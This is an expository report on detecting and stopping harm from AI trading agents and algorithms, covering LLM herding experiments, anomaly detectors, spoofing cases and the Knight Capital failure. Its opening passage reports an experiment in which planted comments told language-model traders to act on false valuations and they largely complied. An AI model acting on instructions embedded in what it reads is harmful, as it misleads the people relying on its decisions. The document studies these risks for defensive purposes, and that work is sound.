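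Agents that act alike may seem to improve a market until the information they share is wrong. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models rose. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily agents follow instructions in what they read. That is a realistic danger if many agents read the same news site.

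#### What volatility cannot show

Volatility, which many monitors track, can miss the problem altogether. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models the price change in each period as

price change = β × direction of the last change + news

where the direction is +1 or −1. If most agents follow the last move, β is positive, and if most trade against it, β is negative. Volatility depends only on the size of β, so it is the same in both markets, as is the volume of trading. But when β is as large as the standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

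A monitor can distinguish the two markets by counting how often successive changes go in the same direction, which here is 84% of the time in the first market and 16% in the second. By Aldridge's formula, 27 observations are enough to identify the type of market with an error rate of at most 5%, but about 2,700 are needed if β is a tenth as large.

A related test on two years of real hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies found no significant tendency for price moves to continue. Hours with large losses still clustered, because volatility tends to stay high or low for a while, an effect the model leaves out.

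### Herding in the laboratory

In economics, herding usually means following other traders against one's own information. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), tests whether language models do this. It repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the current price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee used Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

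The models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models traded one way regardless of their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

This independence was partly a mistake, because the models mostly overlooked what earlier trades revealed about other people's signals. In the second version, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never herded. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore train them to herd.

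Agents can also fail together without herding. Hansen and Lee's experiment originally used white signals for good news and blue for bad. When they made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If a thousand funds had used the older model, they would all have bought on bad news without looking at each other's trades. Hansen and Lee say dependence on the same models is outside the scope of their study, so their main result is not evidence against this risk.

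#### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), studied a choice in which each investor has to guess what the others will do. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can take out their money early. Anyone who leaves gets $1. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise each $1, so every departure hurts those who stay. An investor who stays receives

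2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) dollars

where W is the number who leave and θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves but only $0.79 if the other 29 do. In theory, everyone should leave when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. When θ was in the middle range, some of the thirty copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 left and others stayed. The copies had identical instructions and the least random setting, but they made different predictions about what the others would do.

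Anand and colleagues then changed the payoff so that θ became the probability of being paid at all, while keeping the average return the same. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors now left in large numbers even when θ was as high as 0.8. Each default lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and they stayed too rarely afterward to correct it. The over-cautious trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied had learned in much the same way.

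The split among the DeepSeek investors shows that copies of one model don't always act alike, but agents can differ without being independent. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated markets where every trader used the same language model. The traders' price predictions varied even during bubbles, but their average was far from the asset's true value. A monitor that looked only for identical orders would miss this collective error.

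#### Agents with different objectives

In an October 2026 simulation, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues studied how the length of a bad period depends on an agent's objective (*Agentic AI in Automated Markets*). They trained three types of agent on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI. The "rational" type lost points for volatility and frequent trading, the "manipulator" earned a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" earned one for holding more after prices had risen. They counted an hour as stressful if the agent lost more than 2%.

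Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest stressful episodes, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. These results come from a pilot in which the researchers ran each combination only once and judged the length of episodes by eye from charts. On two of the three coins, one version of the rational agent learned to hold nothing.

Each agent also traded alone against recorded prices, so its sales could not push the price down. Aldridge's later paper shows why this matters. A herd-follower that sells half of a full position after each fall has nothing left after two falls, so its own stress must be short. But its sales prolong the fall for everyone else, so a monitor that judged agents by their own losses would rate herd-followers as a minor, short-lived problem.

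#### From the laboratory to live markets

These experiments show that agents with the same model or training method can make the same mistake, and that changing the instructions, labels or payoffs can trigger it. They don't measure how correlated the agents in any real market are. Most involved one asset and no real money, and several used models that firms have since replaced. Real trading firms also limit what their models can do. The results are most useful as a list of conditions to test, such as a false news story, an unfamiliar type of signal or a small risk of total loss.

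### Simulating a crisis in advance

In an afternoon, a simulation can produce stressed periods that might take decades to appear in live data. A supervisor could give 100 agents similar portfolios, put them through 200 simulated crashes, record what each one sells and calculate the correlation between their sales. This would let the supervisor look for the harmful pattern before real money is involved.

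The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is attempting to build such a tool in *Project Logos*, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. The project compares portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on language models, in the same simulated market. The researchers will observe how the language models interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, to find which conditions make decisions more or less correlated.

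The BIS also plans to examine whether the agents amplify market moves under stress and to test interventions. It has promised a working prototype and a report. As of its June 2026 update, the project was still under way and the BIS had published no results.

The project needs the comparison with fixed-rule managers to show whether the language models sell together because they are language models or because any manager would sell in that situation. But the results may not apply if the real agents have different instructions or if their supplier updates the model. The central banks would need to know which models firms use and repeat the tests after each major update.

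### Registers and crowded positions

Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect reports on the types of AI that firms use and how they were trained. A supervisor could use these reports to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider. Kohli puts the index at 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use, and at about 0.28 for businesses' spending on models. Markets with about 1.5 and 3.6 providers of equal size would have the same index values. The true concentration is probably higher, because several products may run on the same model.

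A supervisor can measure how crowded a position is without knowing anything about the agents' models. Suppose a group of funds together hold 6 million shares of a company, and 1 million change hands on a normal day. If the funds can sell only a tenth of that volume a day without moving the price much, they need 60 days to sell everything. The supervisor can compare this number across shares to see where a rush to sell would do the most damage. Such a rush happened in August 2007, when quantitative funds with similar holdings sold them at the same time. But a supervisor can't tell from holdings what would make the funds sell, and agents with completely different shares can still all decide to move into cash.

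Kohli tested several warning measures in 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings. Each measure was calculated from the first two and a half years of a simulation, then used to predict how far the agents' selling would push down the whole market in the worst five-day periods of the next two and a half. The predictions were scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

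| Measure | R² in economies held back for testing |
|---|---|
| Variability of agents' total trades, adjusted for market volatility and price impact | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' total trades alone | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation of agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

The correlation of trades, which is used to calculate the effective number, was almost useless by itself because it doesn't show how much the agents trade. Shared views also did less harm than one might expect, because an agent that comes to like one share usually sells another to buy it. This mostly moves money between companies and crowds agents into single shares. The market-wide selling came from risk rules that cut all of an agent's holdings at once, and agents from any provider can have such rules.

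One model's error moved prices more when its provider had a larger share of the market. When Kohli gave a false pessimistic view to the agents of a provider with 80% of the market, prices fell by up to 1.05%. When the provider was one of ten equal providers, they fell by 0.19%.

These results come from agents that follow programmed rules, not from real language models. The best measure also uses the price-impact law that Kohli built into the simulator, an advantage it might not have in a real market. Still, the explanation for the low scores of correlation and concentration is plausible. A supervisor with a register should ask firms about their agents' selling rules as well as their models, and could then simulate both using the funds' actual holdings.

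## Detecting harms that have not been defined

Anyone who asks firms about their selling rules, screens prices for collusion or sets a limit for a trading halt has already guessed what the harm will be. But agents may cause harm in ways that nobody has guessed, and a monitor then has much less information about what to look for.

In the mildest version of this problem, a known harm takes a new form. Suppose a monitor flags traders who push a price up and then sell within minutes. A manipulator instead sells steadily through the last hour of trading to lower the closing price. Both tactics are illegal, but the monitor was designed to detect only the first.

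A monitor may also detect a clearly unusual pattern without anyone knowing whether it is harmful. If 300 agents start cancelling orders at exactly seven minutes past every hour, the cause could be manipulation, a software update or something unimportant.

The hardest harm to detect is one that looks normal in every variable the monitor measures. Suppose online sellers' agents learn to charge 5% more to the half of customers who never compare prices, and 5% less to the other half. The average price stays the same, and the number of sales might too. In the terms of quickest-detection theory, each reading supplies no evidence (D is zero), so the detection delay h/D has no limit. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm won't help, so the monitor needs a new measurement, in this case the price each type of customer pays.

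### How anomaly detection works

When nobody can describe the harm, the usual approach is anomaly detection, which has three steps:

1. **Learn a baseline.** A program studies a period that its designers regard as ordinary and learns which measurements usually go together.
2. **Score new data.** The program gives each new observation a score for how badly it fits the baseline.
3. **Set a cut-off.** The designers use data from another period to choose the score above which the program raises an alarm.

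For the first two steps, many designers use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. The anomaly score is the size of the reconstruction error. Suppose a share's order book usually holds about as many bids as offers. A network that can store only one number will learn to store their common size. It can reconstruct a book with 3,000 bids and 3,000 offers almost perfectly, but it might reconstruct a book with 300 bids and 3,000 offers as 1,650 of each.

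*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) tested this approach on options on BANKNIFTY, an Indian share index. The Indian securities regulator had alleged that the index was manipulated on 18 days in 2023 and 2024 to benefit large options positions. On 15 of those days, the alleged method was to push the index up and let it fall back. On the other three, it was to sell through the final hour.

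The autoencoder used three measurements a minute for each option, including how fast the option's sensitivity to the index was changing. Chen and Hybinette trained it on data from 2022, which has no days on the regulator's list, and used 2023 data to set the cut-off for an alarm. They then tested it on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of them listed. It raised an alarm on all ten, but also on 31 others, so only 24% of its alarms matched a listed day. Six other models caught seven to ten of the listed days, and 19% to 27% of their alarms matched one. One model used separate baselines for calm and volatile markets, to avoid mistaking volatility for manipulation. It raised 26 alarms but missed three listed days.

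The 31 extra alarms could be ordinary turbulence or manipulation that the regulator has not listed. To find out, Chen and Hybinette calculated how much each measurement had contributed to each alarm. The pattern of contributions was almost identical on listed and unlisted days, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Chen and Hybinette consider this consistent with unlisted manipulation, but we would expect the same result if the detector responds to any fast-moving day, whatever the cause. Somebody would have to investigate the 31 days to settle the question.

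An anomaly score measures only how much something differs from the baseline in the training data. DeLise (2023) writes in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* that "a high anomaly score is not alone evidence of a crime". Anomaly scoring can also miss harm. If sellers were already colluding during the training period, collusion is part of the baseline and gets a low score.

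#### Adding known cases

DeLise tested two versions of an anomaly detector on a month of order-book data for one futures product on the Montreal exchange. Of the 5.2 million records, 293 were labelled, all of them confirmed anomalies. The basic version learned to place ordinary records close to a central point and scored each record by its distance from that point. The second version also learned to push the labelled cases away from the centre. Across the trials, the labelled cases scored on average 1.5 to 3 times as high as the other records, and the second version always did better.

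That is an improvement, but these averages don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise. With one labelled record in about 17,800, even if a detector caught every case and had a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, about 95% of its alarms would be false. The labels also come from investigators, who can label only the kinds of fraud they recognise.

Chen and Hybinette's results give some evidence of how well detectors catch a known harm in a new form. The test year contained two days of selling through the final hour, and five of the seven models missed one of them. Two days are too few for a firm conclusion, but a detector built around a sudden rise and fall has little to detect on a day without one.

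They also tested their method on thinly traded American shares, using dates from a 2026 SEC complaint against a trader. Prices rose and then reversed as they had in India, but at a different typical speed. A score based on this shape ranked a day named in the complaint above a day that was not 91% of the time for one share and 81% for another. Describing a harm by its shape may therefore help a monitor recognise it in a new market, but someone must first know the shape.

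### Changes that a detector overlooks

A detector can miss a large change if it is of a kind the detector is not designed to detect. Suppose a monitor measures the shortfall of bids in two shares once a second. On ordinary days both readings average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, so when bids are thin in one share, an investor who needs cash can usually sell the other. Then the market makers in both shares adopt the same model, and the correlation between the readings rises to 0.8. Investors now often find bids thin in both shares at once.

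Each share by itself looks the same as before. If the monitor runs a CUSUM on each one, tuned to a rise in the mean, each CUSUM will keep raising alarms at its false-alarm rate of, say, one per 1,000 readings, regardless of the change. Running a CUSUM on the two shares' total shortfall would help somewhat, because correlation makes the total more variable. By Siegmund's approximation, the first alarm would come after about 130 readings.

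A CUSUM designed for this change would need only about 14. For a correlation that rises from 0 to 0.8, D is −½ × ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51, almost the same as for a rise of one standard deviation in the mean. The data contain plenty of evidence of the change, but the other detectors don't use it.

It would be convenient to have one test that detects every kind of change. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that no such test exists. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change that is really there. Janssen showed that any test has a limited amount of power to distribute among unrelated kinds of change. If α is the false-alarm rate and K is the size of the change, then

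sum over kinds of change of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

With α at 5% and K at 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5. A test designed for one particular change of this size would detect it 64% of the time. A test that divided its power equally among 100 unrelated kinds of change could detect each at most 21% of the time. With 1,000 kinds, the figure is at most 10%, not much higher than the test's 5% false alarm rate.

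The proof covers any test, so the same limit applies to a neural network. More data make a given change easier to detect, but the limit always applies to some smaller changes. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) adds that no adaptive test (one that uses the data to decide what to look for) is superior overall.

People may not realise which changes their test detects best. According to Janssen, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median, although it compares two whole distributions and many people use it as an all-purpose check. Janssen advises statisticians to learn which changes their tests detect best and to choose tests that suit their priorities.

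This suggests running several specialised detectors in one monitor. If the monitor runs ten CUSUMs, each for a different kind of change, the threshold h has to rise by about ln 10, or 2.3, to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. That adds about five readings to the detection delay when D is 0.5. The added delay is small, but the designers still have to think of the ten kinds of change.

### Baselines that absorb slow harm

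Markets also change for innocent reasons, so a monitor may keep updating its baseline. A simple rule is

new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × latest reading

If the average reading begins to drift upward by 0.005 standard deviations per step, each step adds 0.005 to the gap between the readings and the baseline, and the update removes 1% of the gap. The gap stops growing at 0.5 standard deviations, where 1% of it equals 0.005.

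| Steps since the drift began | Rise from the original level | Adapting baseline | Gap the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

After 1,000 steps the level has moved by five standard deviations, which would be obvious if it happened in one day. But an alarm triggered by any single reading at least three standard deviations above the baseline would still go off for only about 0.6% of readings.

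CUSUM would detect a lasting gap of 0.5. But if the drift is ten times slower, the gap settles at 0.05. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation would raise an alarm about every 660 readings instead of every 1,000 without drift, a difference the staff could easily miss. Over 10,000 steps, the level would still move by five standard deviations. A manipulator who knew the update rule could keep the drift slow enough to stay below the threshold.

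A fixed baseline doesn't have this weakness. Chen and Hybinette used 2022 as the baseline for judging 2024. But harmless changes also accumulate against a fixed baseline. Options quotes have multiplied since 2017, so a detector that still used that year's figure would raise an alarm every day. The chosen period may also have contained harm. The regulator listed no days in 2022, but that doesn't prove that no harm occurred. New markets, such as the proposed ones open only to AI agents, would have no history to use as a baseline.

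It makes sense to keep both kinds of baseline. If readings are close to the adapting baseline but far from the fixed one, the market has changed slowly, and somebody should find out why before resetting the fixed baseline. This comparison could run once a quarter, since slow changes don't need more frequent checks.

### How spoofing became a defined harm

The history of spoofing shows how a strange trading pattern turns into a harm that a monitor can look for. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes a typical case from 2011. Coscia wanted to sell five copper futures contracts slightly above the market price. His program placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand seem strong, and the five contracts sold. It then drove the price down with orders to sell 184 contracts, bought five contracts back at the lower price and cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about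 two thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

Cancelling orders isn't suspicious by itself. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, often because prices have moved. An anomaly detector that measured only cancellations would therefore have trouble separating Coscia from honest traders, because the difference lies in what they intended.

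Before 2010, American authorities pursued spoofing under general bans on manipulation and deception, according to Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act then banned it by name on futures exchanges and defined it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. In its May 2013 guidance, the CFTC explained that recklessness is not enough for a violation and that traders may cancel orders in good faith. A single instance can break the law if the trader had the forbidden intent.

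#### The Sarao case

Navinder Sarao, the best-known spoofer, began before the statute existed. In June 2009 Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from home in Britain, asked a software company for a function to cancel his orders if the market came close to them. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) describes how he used it. Sarao's program placed several sell orders at once, often for 500 or 600 contracts each, when the average order was for seven. It kept moving them to stay a few price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. This pushed the price down, and Sarao profited by selling contracts and buying them back at a lower price.

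On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, Sarao's layered orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders for more than two hours. He changed orders covering more than 20 million contracts that day, while all other traders together changed orders covering fewer than 19 million. Almost any anomaly detector would have flagged his account. The exchange could also see who was responsible, because every order carried a code for the trader.

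The exchange's staff had noticed Sarao six weeks earlier. On 23 March they told his broker that Sarao had just received 1,613 error messages in five minutes. LaBerta believes these arose when other traders tried to accept orders that Sarao had already cancelled. The broker told Sarao that such conduct was not allowed. Sarao apologised and said he had only been showing a friend what the "high frequency geeks" did almost all day.

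The charges became public on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had by then used the layering program on more than 400 trading days and made over $40 million from E-mini trading. The agency alleged that the spoofing had continued until at least that month. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*). A court ordered him to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a $25.7 million penalty, and banned him from trading for life (CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*).

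The lack of a definition explains only part of the delay. In the criminal complaint, the spoofing charge covers a single day in March 2014. The trading of April and May 2010 is charged as fraud and manipulation, so prosecutors had laws they could use against it. The exchange had the data and had seen an unusual pattern, but it took years for anyone to build a case that the pattern was harmful.

#### Detectors after the definition

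Once intent was the test, investigators knew what to measure. They looked for signs that a trader never wanted the large orders to go through. These are some of the figures from Coscia's trial:

| Measure | Coscia | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of small orders that traded | 35.61% | – |
| Share of large orders that traded | 0.08% | – |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% (high-frequency traders) |
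| Average order size as a percentage of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% |

A program can calculate all of these from an exchange's records, but judging intent requires other evidence. At the trial, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tried to detect spoofing on crypto exchanges as it happens. They trained a neural network to predict how a new order would affect the price within the next second, given the order's size and its distance from the current price. They used these predictions to calculate how much a spoofer could expect to gain by placing the order. Over four days, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The method doesn't show whether traders meant to mislead anyone, so an exchange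 that acted on every such order would probably punish many honest traders.

The definition helped authorities act faster in at least one case. National Law Review's *CFTC Takes Quick Action Against UAE Traders for Alleged Spoofing* reports that the CFTC and the Chicago exchange moved against two traders within a few months of the trading. But Coscia's indictment came three years after he stopped spoofing, even with the statute in force.

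### Measuring who gains and who loses

A monitor can measure outcomes even when their causes are unknown. For example, it could compare the price each group of customers pays for a share with the price five minutes later. If small investors regularly buy just before the price falls back, somebody may be profiting at their expense. The same approach would reveal the sellers' agents that overcharge customers who don't compare prices, as long as the monitor records prices by type of customer.

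Coscia's gains came largely from other trading firms. An employee of one firm testified that it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and an employee of another that it lost $10,000 in an hour. A large firm could easily dismiss either loss as bad luck. A monitor that added up the results of everyone who traded with Coscia would have had a better chance of detecting the pattern than any one firm.

Detecting harm by adding up outcomes can still take a long time. Suppose a new strategy costs small investors an average of one cent more per share, and their daily average result normally has a standard deviation of ten cents. If CUSUM is set to give one false alarm per 1,000 trading days, it would take about 243 trading days, or nearly a year, to detect this shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

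Profits are also an unreliable guide to the damage. Sarao made $876,823 on 4 May 2010 and $879,018 two days later, when the market crashed, so nobody could have identified the day of the crash from his profits. In a selling cascade, everyone who profits may have done nothing wrong and just happened to buy near the bottom. Steady gains are often innocent too, because market makers depend on them and some traders are better than others. Monitoring outcomes can show where to investigate, but investigators need a second source of evidence before they can call the gains wrongful.

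### Complaints and near misses

People affected by a harm sometimes notice it before any detector does. According to the law firm Hagens Berman, the Sarao case began when an outsider spent hundreds of hours on an analysis and took it to the CFTC. The firm represented this whistleblower and had an interest in the credit. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* quotes a Bloomberg report with the same account, but Bloomberg's source is a lawyer for the whistleblower, so the report isn't independent confirmation.

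The American reward scheme for whistleblowers favours harms that the law already covers. City AM's *Why the “flash crash” whistleblower is in line for millions* explains that whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, if these total at least $1 million. A person who discovers a harm that breaks no rule gets nothing, because there are no sanctions to share.

A near-miss report describes an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation has used confidential near-miss reports for decades. In a market, a firm might report that its own limits stopped an agent from selling its whole portfolio after a false news story, or that a run of automatic sales ended only because one large buyer happened to arrive. Firms see such events often enough to learn from them, but regulators usually hear only about the ones that end badly. American exchanges already record one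 kind of near miss by counting the stocks that reach a price limit and recover without a pause.

The main objection to relying on reports is that the people who make them have their own interests. Firms may keep quiet about errors that could lead to a fine. If the regulator promises not to punish those who report, some may report to escape punishment. Competitors may use complaints to slow each other down. Sarao himself complained to the exchange about "mass manipulation" by high-frequency traders and named one who he said did it all day. Although his complaint was self-serving, it was not necessarily false.

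People also can't report harms they don't notice. A customer who pays 5% too much because of an agent's guess about their habits won't know to complain, and neither will the owner of an agent that loses a fraction of a cent on every trade. Complaints will therefore tend to reveal harms that are sudden or fall on experts, and miss those spread thinly over the public.

### Looking for new harms in simulations

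Researchers can also use simulation to find harms that nobody has thought of. Hammond and colleagues recommend open-ended simulations, in which researchers let many agents interact and watch what develops, instead of testing for one specific failure. If a harmful pattern emerges, researchers could train a monitor to detect it in live data, much as designers of a CUSUM choose a distribution for the harmful case.

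Darius and colleagues used written scenarios for a similar purpose. They worked through how AI agents might interact in an electricity grid and in a welfare system, and noted each way the whole system could go wrong. One result in the welfare scenario was implicit social scoring, which nobody would find by looking for crashes or high prices. Scenarios take little effort to write and can cover harms that unfold over years, but they don't show how likely those harms are.

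A simulation contains only what its designers build in, so Hammond and colleagues also call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The same question applies to simulators of known risks, such as Project Logos.

Somebody also has to recognise the harm in the results. If researchers run a market 10,000 times, they can't read every transaction. They might rank the runs by how much the worst-off tenth of customers lost and study the top hundred. That would be a sensible start, but it would miss any harm that doesn't appear as a loss to those customers.

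### Broad legal standards and the choice of what counts as harm

Lawmakers can write a rule broad enough to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Alongside its ban on spoofing, the Dodd-Frank Act forbids traders to show intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, when exchanges set the prices used to settle contracts. The CFTC's guidance describes an orderly market partly by its outcomes, such as a rational relationship between consecutive prices and a strong correlation between price changes and trading volume.

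Trading firms objected that "orderly" was vague and subjective and would let officials condemn a trade in hindsight. The Chicago exchange's owner added that nobody can assess market conditions before every order when orders take milliseconds. The CFTC replied that it would judge traders by what they knew or should have known at the time. In FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)*, a former head of enforcement at the CFTC argued that the uncertainty was driving commercial firms out of the closing period and reducing liquidity. If so, the rule may have made prices easier to move at the close, even though it was meant to keep trading orderly then.

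The narrower ban on spoofing avoids much of this uncertainty. The appeals court rejected Coscia's argument that the ban was too vague, partly because prosecutors have to prove that a trader intended to cancel an order when placing it. But that requirement makes the ban a poor fit for AI agents. Prosecutors proved Coscia's intent from his instructions to a programmer and from the program's rules for cancelling orders. If a program learned the same pattern by trial and error, there might be no such instructions or rules. Carelessness by the program's owner wouldn't be enough for spoofing. If it amounted to recklessness, it could be enough under the broader standard, but only for trading that disrupts the close.

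Under any broad standard, somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. Darius and colleagues say that people should judge a system's effects against its goal, but a market has several goals that can conflict. Ripple's opinion quotes another court's summary of the dispute over high-frequency trading. Supporters say that it makes markets more liquid, while critics say that fast firms detect what ordinary investors are doing and make them trade at worse prices. Congress may well have been right to ban Sarao's method and leave most of his rivals' methods legal, but no detector could have made that distinction from the data.

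The sellers that charge some customers 5% more and others 5% less raise the same question. An official who cares about average prices would find no harm, while one who cares about customers with little time or confidence would find a lot. An exchange is badly placed to choose between these views because it earns fees from the trading it would judge. Elected lawmakers have a better claim to decide, but they are slow. A regulator could publish which outcomes it tracks, so that people can dispute the choice before it bases an alarm on them.

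It would also help to set a lower standard for questioning a firm than for penalizing it. An unusual pattern or a lopsided outcome is enough reason to ask a firm what it is doing, while a fine or a prison sentence should require a defined offence. Questioning works only if somebody checks the answers. In July 2010 Sarao told Eurex, a German exchange, that he entered and deleted every order by hand, but a broker's compliance staff had already seen in March that he was using an automated program.

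## From alarm to action

An alarm limits harm only if somebody with the power to stop the trading receives it and acts. In Sarao's case that took years. Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, received its first warning about an hour and a half before the damage, but nobody treated it as an alarm.

### Ninety-seven emails before the opening

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, partly through a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

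The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

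Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out new orders for each customer order it received. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million a minute. The trading also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more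 than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

The staff had a second warning at the opening, when senior employees saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise alerts, and it lagged in heavy trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

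Instead, the technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That left Power Peg active on those servers too, and the problem got worse.

The SEC does not state how many other automatic messages went to the employees who received the error emails. If there were thousands, treating each one as an alarm would have produced mostly false alarms. But an error naming a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier was presumably unusual. A simple rule could have flagged any new type of error that appeared dozens of times on the morning of a software change. Knight would also have needed to make an employee responsible for responding, and to allow that employee to keep the router switched off at 9:30.

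Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier incident, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### Who can stop what

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for the orders they send to market. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed.

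Knight had controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. A price cap also covered the router's orders, but not orders for the opening auction that customers had sent before the market opened, which included all 212 customer orders. The last check has to come after the last program that can change an order. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the mismatch almost immediately.

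The European Union's equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, is more specific. It requires algorithmic trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. To guard against failures much like Knight's, a trading program must switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it on again. Firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue, and they must know which program and which trader or client each order came from.

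A kill switch stops new trades but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, and its positions had grown at a steady pace until then, it would still have had to sell nearly $800 million of shares and buy back about $700 million of shares it had sold short. This is the main reason to prefer limits that apply before an order is sent.

Others can intervene if the firm does not. A clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and guarantees payment, can demand more collateral from a member whose position looks dangerous.

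| Who | What they see in time to act | What they can stop | What the stop leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm or broker | All its own orders and positions | One program, one desk or all its trading | Positions it already holds |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | One member's orders and access, or trading in one share | The same firm's orders elsewhere |
| Clearing house | Members' positions in the products it clears | A member's ability to take on more risk | Orders already in the book |
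| Regulator | What firms and exchanges report | A firm, or trading in a share, within its own country | Trading abroad |

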